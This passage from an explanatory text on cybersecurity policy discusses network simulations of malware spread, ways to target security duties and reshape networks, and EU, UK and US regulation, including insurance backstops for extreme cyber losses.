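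A regulator can avoid the question of blame by requiring protection directly. *Building Resilience in Cybersecurity* (Awiszus, Bell and colleagues, 2022) tests such requirements in a simulated network. Malware starts at one random firm and spreads as in the SIR model, crossing each link at a rate of 0.1. Each firm chooses its recovery rate, which is its security level. Its loss is the expected time it spends infected, and each increase in security costs more than the last.

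Awiszus and colleagues prove that an equilibrium exists and use an example with two linked firms to show that it does not generally minimise total cost. Both firms choose a recovery rate of 1.068, while a rate of 1.098 would minimise their combined cost. The excess is less than 0.1 percent of total cost.

It is much larger in networks of 50 firms. Awiszus and colleagues compared an even network, in which every pair of firms is equally likely to be linked, with a hub network, in which new links tend to go to firms that already have many. Both have about 200 links. Starting from the equilibrium, in which central firms already choose more security than others, they added a fixed amount of security and divided it among the firms by different rules. The table gives the fall in total cost, which includes the cost of the extra security.

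| Who gets the extra security | Even network | Hub network |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone equally | 9.9% | 9.0% |
| More for firms with more links | 10.6% | 11.3% |
| More for firms on more shortest paths | 10.8% | 12.3% |
| More for firms that already invest more | 10.2% | 9.6% |
| Less for firms with more links | 8.2% | 6.7% |
| Less for firms on more shortest paths | 0.5% | 3.4% |

Most of the gain comes from simply requiring more security. Targeting central firms adds about one percentage point in the even network and three in the hub network, but targeting the wrong firms can waste nearly all the effort.

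Concentrating the duties on very few firms also fails. Here, the extra security goes only to the firms with the most links.

| Share of firms with extra duties | Even network | Hub network |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.5% | 8.0% |
| 20% | 7.2% | 11.2% |
| 50% | 10.4% | 12.1% |
| 100% | 10.6% | 11.3% |

Central firms already spend heavily on security in equilibrium, so each further improvement at those firms is expensive. Awiszus and colleagues suggest placing duties on the half of firms with the most links. Selecting firms by shortest paths works slightly better but requires a map of the whole network, whereas firms can report their number of links in a questionnaire.

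The calculation assumes that firms keep their original security choices when the extra security is added. In practice, firms would want to cut back, because safer neighbours make their own protection less valuable. A rule would therefore have to set the total level of security each firm must reach. The simulation also leaves out attackers who respond to the new defences, and its parameters are illustrative.

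### Changing the network

Security duties may not be enough to prevent large outbreaks in larger networks. Awiszus and colleagues simulated networks of 1,000 firms that recover ten times as fast as malware crosses a link. When links were spread evenly, large outbreaks appeared once firms had more than about 11 links on average. When some firms were hubs with far more links than the rest, large outbreaks already occurred at an average of ten. As such a hub network grows without limit, its biggest hubs keep gaining links, so no fixed recovery rate can rule out a large outbreak.

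Awiszus and colleagues therefore changed the network until large outbreaks disappeared. Longer routes between firms slow the exchange of data, so they measured this drawback by the average number of steps between two firms.

| Change to the hub network | Amount needed | Average steps between firms |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 2.96 |
| Remove random links | 30–35% of links | 3.37–3.47 |
| Remove the links on the most shortest paths | 14% of links | 3.30 |
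| Split the busiest nodes, separating their largest neighbours | 60 splits | 3.24 |
| Split the busiest nodes, keeping their largest neighbours together | 80 splits | 3.36 |

Splitting a node means giving its work to two nodes, each with half of its links. The best way of splitting nodes lengthens the average route by 9 percent, while removing the most central links lengthens it by 11 percent.

Average distance understates how much removing links disrupts businesses. Fourteen percent of the links is about 700 connections, and a business may need any of them, for example to give a supplier access. Firms can often keep a connection but make it harder to cross, for example with a firewall or traffic monitoring. Awiszus and colleagues count this as a form of removal. Splitting is practical for a company's own servers, but a regulator could hardly order an independent firm to split in two.

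### Security laws in the EU, the UK and the US

The EU adopted the NIS2 directive in December 2022 and gave member states until 17 October 2024 to write it into national law. The directive places duties on medium-sized and large organisations in important sectors and generally exempts small ones. Awiszus and colleagues, who discuss the proposal for the directive, see strong support for this size limit in their results. But their simulation measures links, and a small firm can have important ones. A refrigeration contractor with few employees would probably have been exempt. The directive partly addresses this by making larger customers responsible for managing their suppliers' security.

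Governments can also regulate products, since one safer product protects every firm that uses it. From 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, as adopted in 2024, requires makers of connected products to report flaws that attackers are exploiting. Its main security requirements apply from 11 December 2027. A UK law in force since April 2024 bans universal default passwords, a source of correlated risk, on consumer devices.

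The UK's main reform, the Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill, was still before Parliament in the autumn of 2026. It was introduced on 12 November 2025, according to its *Explanatory Notes* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2025). According to UK Parliament, the bill would amend the 2018 regulations on the systems that essential activities rely on. It would also extend duties to data centres and to companies that manage other firms' IT, which are hubs in the network models. According to the compliance site ComplianceHub.Wiki (2026), the bill reached the House of Lords on 25 June 2026, with committee stage due to start on 1 September. The site's forecast is that the bill will become law in late 2026 but have little practical effect until about 2028.

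The government has kept adding to the bill. Woollacott (2026), in *UK gov floats new essential services measures*, reports that the government was considering a ban on buying from risky vendors, which would in effect remove links from the network. An amendment of 19 October concerns incidents involving AI, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

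Awiszus and colleagues (2023) describe US law as strict for the government and vague for business. The federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, keeps a list of flaws that attackers are known to exploit. It requires civilian agencies to repair newly listed flaws within two weeks but only recommends the list to private firms. State laws such as California's demand "reasonable" security without defining it. Such vague terms do not go out of date, but they leave firms unsure what they have to do. Fixed deadlines are clearer but can become too slow. Two weeks is a long time if attackers typically exploit a new flaw within hours, as CrowdStrike estimates. A 2022 law also told CISA to write rules requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report major incidents within 72 hours.

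### Internet providers and shared warnings

Internet providers could clean up many infected machines at once, since just 50 providers account for more than half of the sources of spam. Van Eeten and colleagues describe a 2008 proposal to make providers liable for infected machines on their networks and to charge fixed damages to those that ignore requests to remove the machines. They point out that providers do not cause the infections and would bear substantial costs.

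Several countries chose softer measures. Germany funded a call centre to which internet providers could send customers who needed help. Dutch providers with more than 90 percent of the market signed a commitment to fight infections on their networks, and Australian providers were preparing a voluntary code. Van Eeten and colleagues found no data on how many machines these efforts cleaned.

As in the two-firm game, a voluntary code can hold if each provider gains from cleaning up when its rivals do too. Otherwise it needs penalties. Kunreuther and Heal give the example of an airline association whose members could refuse transferred bags from airlines that do not screen them. Large companies could likewise refuse to connect suppliers that fail a basic security check, which would protect the companies from unsafe partners and give suppliers a reason to invest. Muncaster (2026) reports in *Government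 Launches Cyber Resilience Pledge, Claiming 60+ Signatories* that in July 2026 more than 60 organisations, including Microsoft UK and Vodafone, signed the UK government's voluntary Cyber Resilience Pledge.

Sharing warnings about attacks raises the same problem. Suppose that reporting an attack costs a firm $5,000 in legal advice and staff time and saves each of nine others $2,000. The others save $18,000 in total, but the firm gains nothing, so it has no financial reason to report. If only firms that report their own attacks can see the others' warnings, each of the ten pays $5,000 to report and saves $18,000 from the others' warnings. Smaller firms may still be unable to afford to report. A legal duty to report would also cover firms that prefer to stay outside the group.

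Awiszus and colleagues argue that early warning matters most for highly connected firms, because disconnecting or securing them quickly can stop a large outbreak. That favours rules requiring these firms to report incidents within hours and isolated firms within days. Governments also limit who receives the information. The UK amendment of 19 October would restrict international sharing to the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance.

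### A government backstop for extreme losses

A backstop is a government promise to pay part of insured losses above a certain level. The argument for it is that private insurers cannot hold enough capital for the worst outbreaks. In the worked example of an insurer with 1,000 clients, the capital needed for a rare outbreak raised the premium from $2,000 to about $6,000.

Suppose the government pays 80 percent of claims above $12 million. The insurer then needs about $19 million of capital instead of $50 million, and the premium falls to about $2,900. The government's expected cost is about $620 a year per client. Even if the government charged clients that amount, they would pay only about $3,500 in total. This is because a government can borrow after a disaster and does not need to raise capital from investors in advance.

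The main objection to a backstop is that it weakens the incentive to prevent losses. Suppose a client can halve its chance of infection in an outbreak. This cuts expected claims by $510 a year, which the insurer could pass on as a discount if there were no backstop. With the backstop, the insurer bears only a fifth of each additional claim in an outbreak, so it saves only $102. Charging every client the same $620 does not restore the incentive, because the charge does not depend on the client's protection. The backstop thus weakens the link between premiums and security for outbreaks, where one firm's protection helps others most.

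Awiszus and colleagues discuss Lemnitzer's 2021 proposal for a state guarantee that policyholders repay through compulsory surcharges after an extreme event. They suggest dividing the surcharge according to how many of each policyholder's links would have to be removed to prevent large outbreaks. Each such link counts once for each of the two firms it connects. If there are 700 of these links and a hub has 70 of them, the hub's share is 70/1,400, or 5 percent, which is $500,000 of a $10 million surcharge. In their simulated hub network, a few hubs would pay most of the total, which would give them a reason to cut or secure those links.

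The formula requires a map of the network, which insurers rarely have. It also measures only contagion, so it would not account for a shared failure such as the CrowdStrike outage. And if the surcharge applies only to firms that hold cyber insurance, the hubs facing the largest bills might drop their cover. Making basic protection a condition of the guarantee is simpler and requires no map, but the condition would have to include checks during the contract, for the same reason that insurers have to check during the contract.

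Lemnitzer takes as a model the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, which the US Congress passed after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Under its 2019 renewal, which runs to the end of 2027, the government pays 80 percent of an insurer's losses above a deductible. The programme can cover cyber losses, but only if the government certifies the event as an act of terrorism, which excludes ordinary criminal malware. In September 2022 the US Treasury asked for public comments on whether extreme cyber incidents need a separate federal insurance scheme, and the 2023 National Cybersecurity Strategy promised to assess this. In 2026 the Swiss Re Institute and the London School of Economics were still arguing that governments should share these losses. The UK's terrorism reinsurer, Pool Re, covers physical damage from cyber terrorism but not an outbreak that only stops computers from working.

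Governments may end up paying even without a formal scheme. In September 2025, the UK government guaranteed a £1.5 billion loan to Jaguar Land Rover to support its suppliers after the cyberattack on the company. Firms that expect such help have less reason to buy insurance or protect themselves, and the government collects no premium beforehand and sets no security conditions. A formal backstop would also weaken incentives, but the government could set the qualifying conditions in advance.
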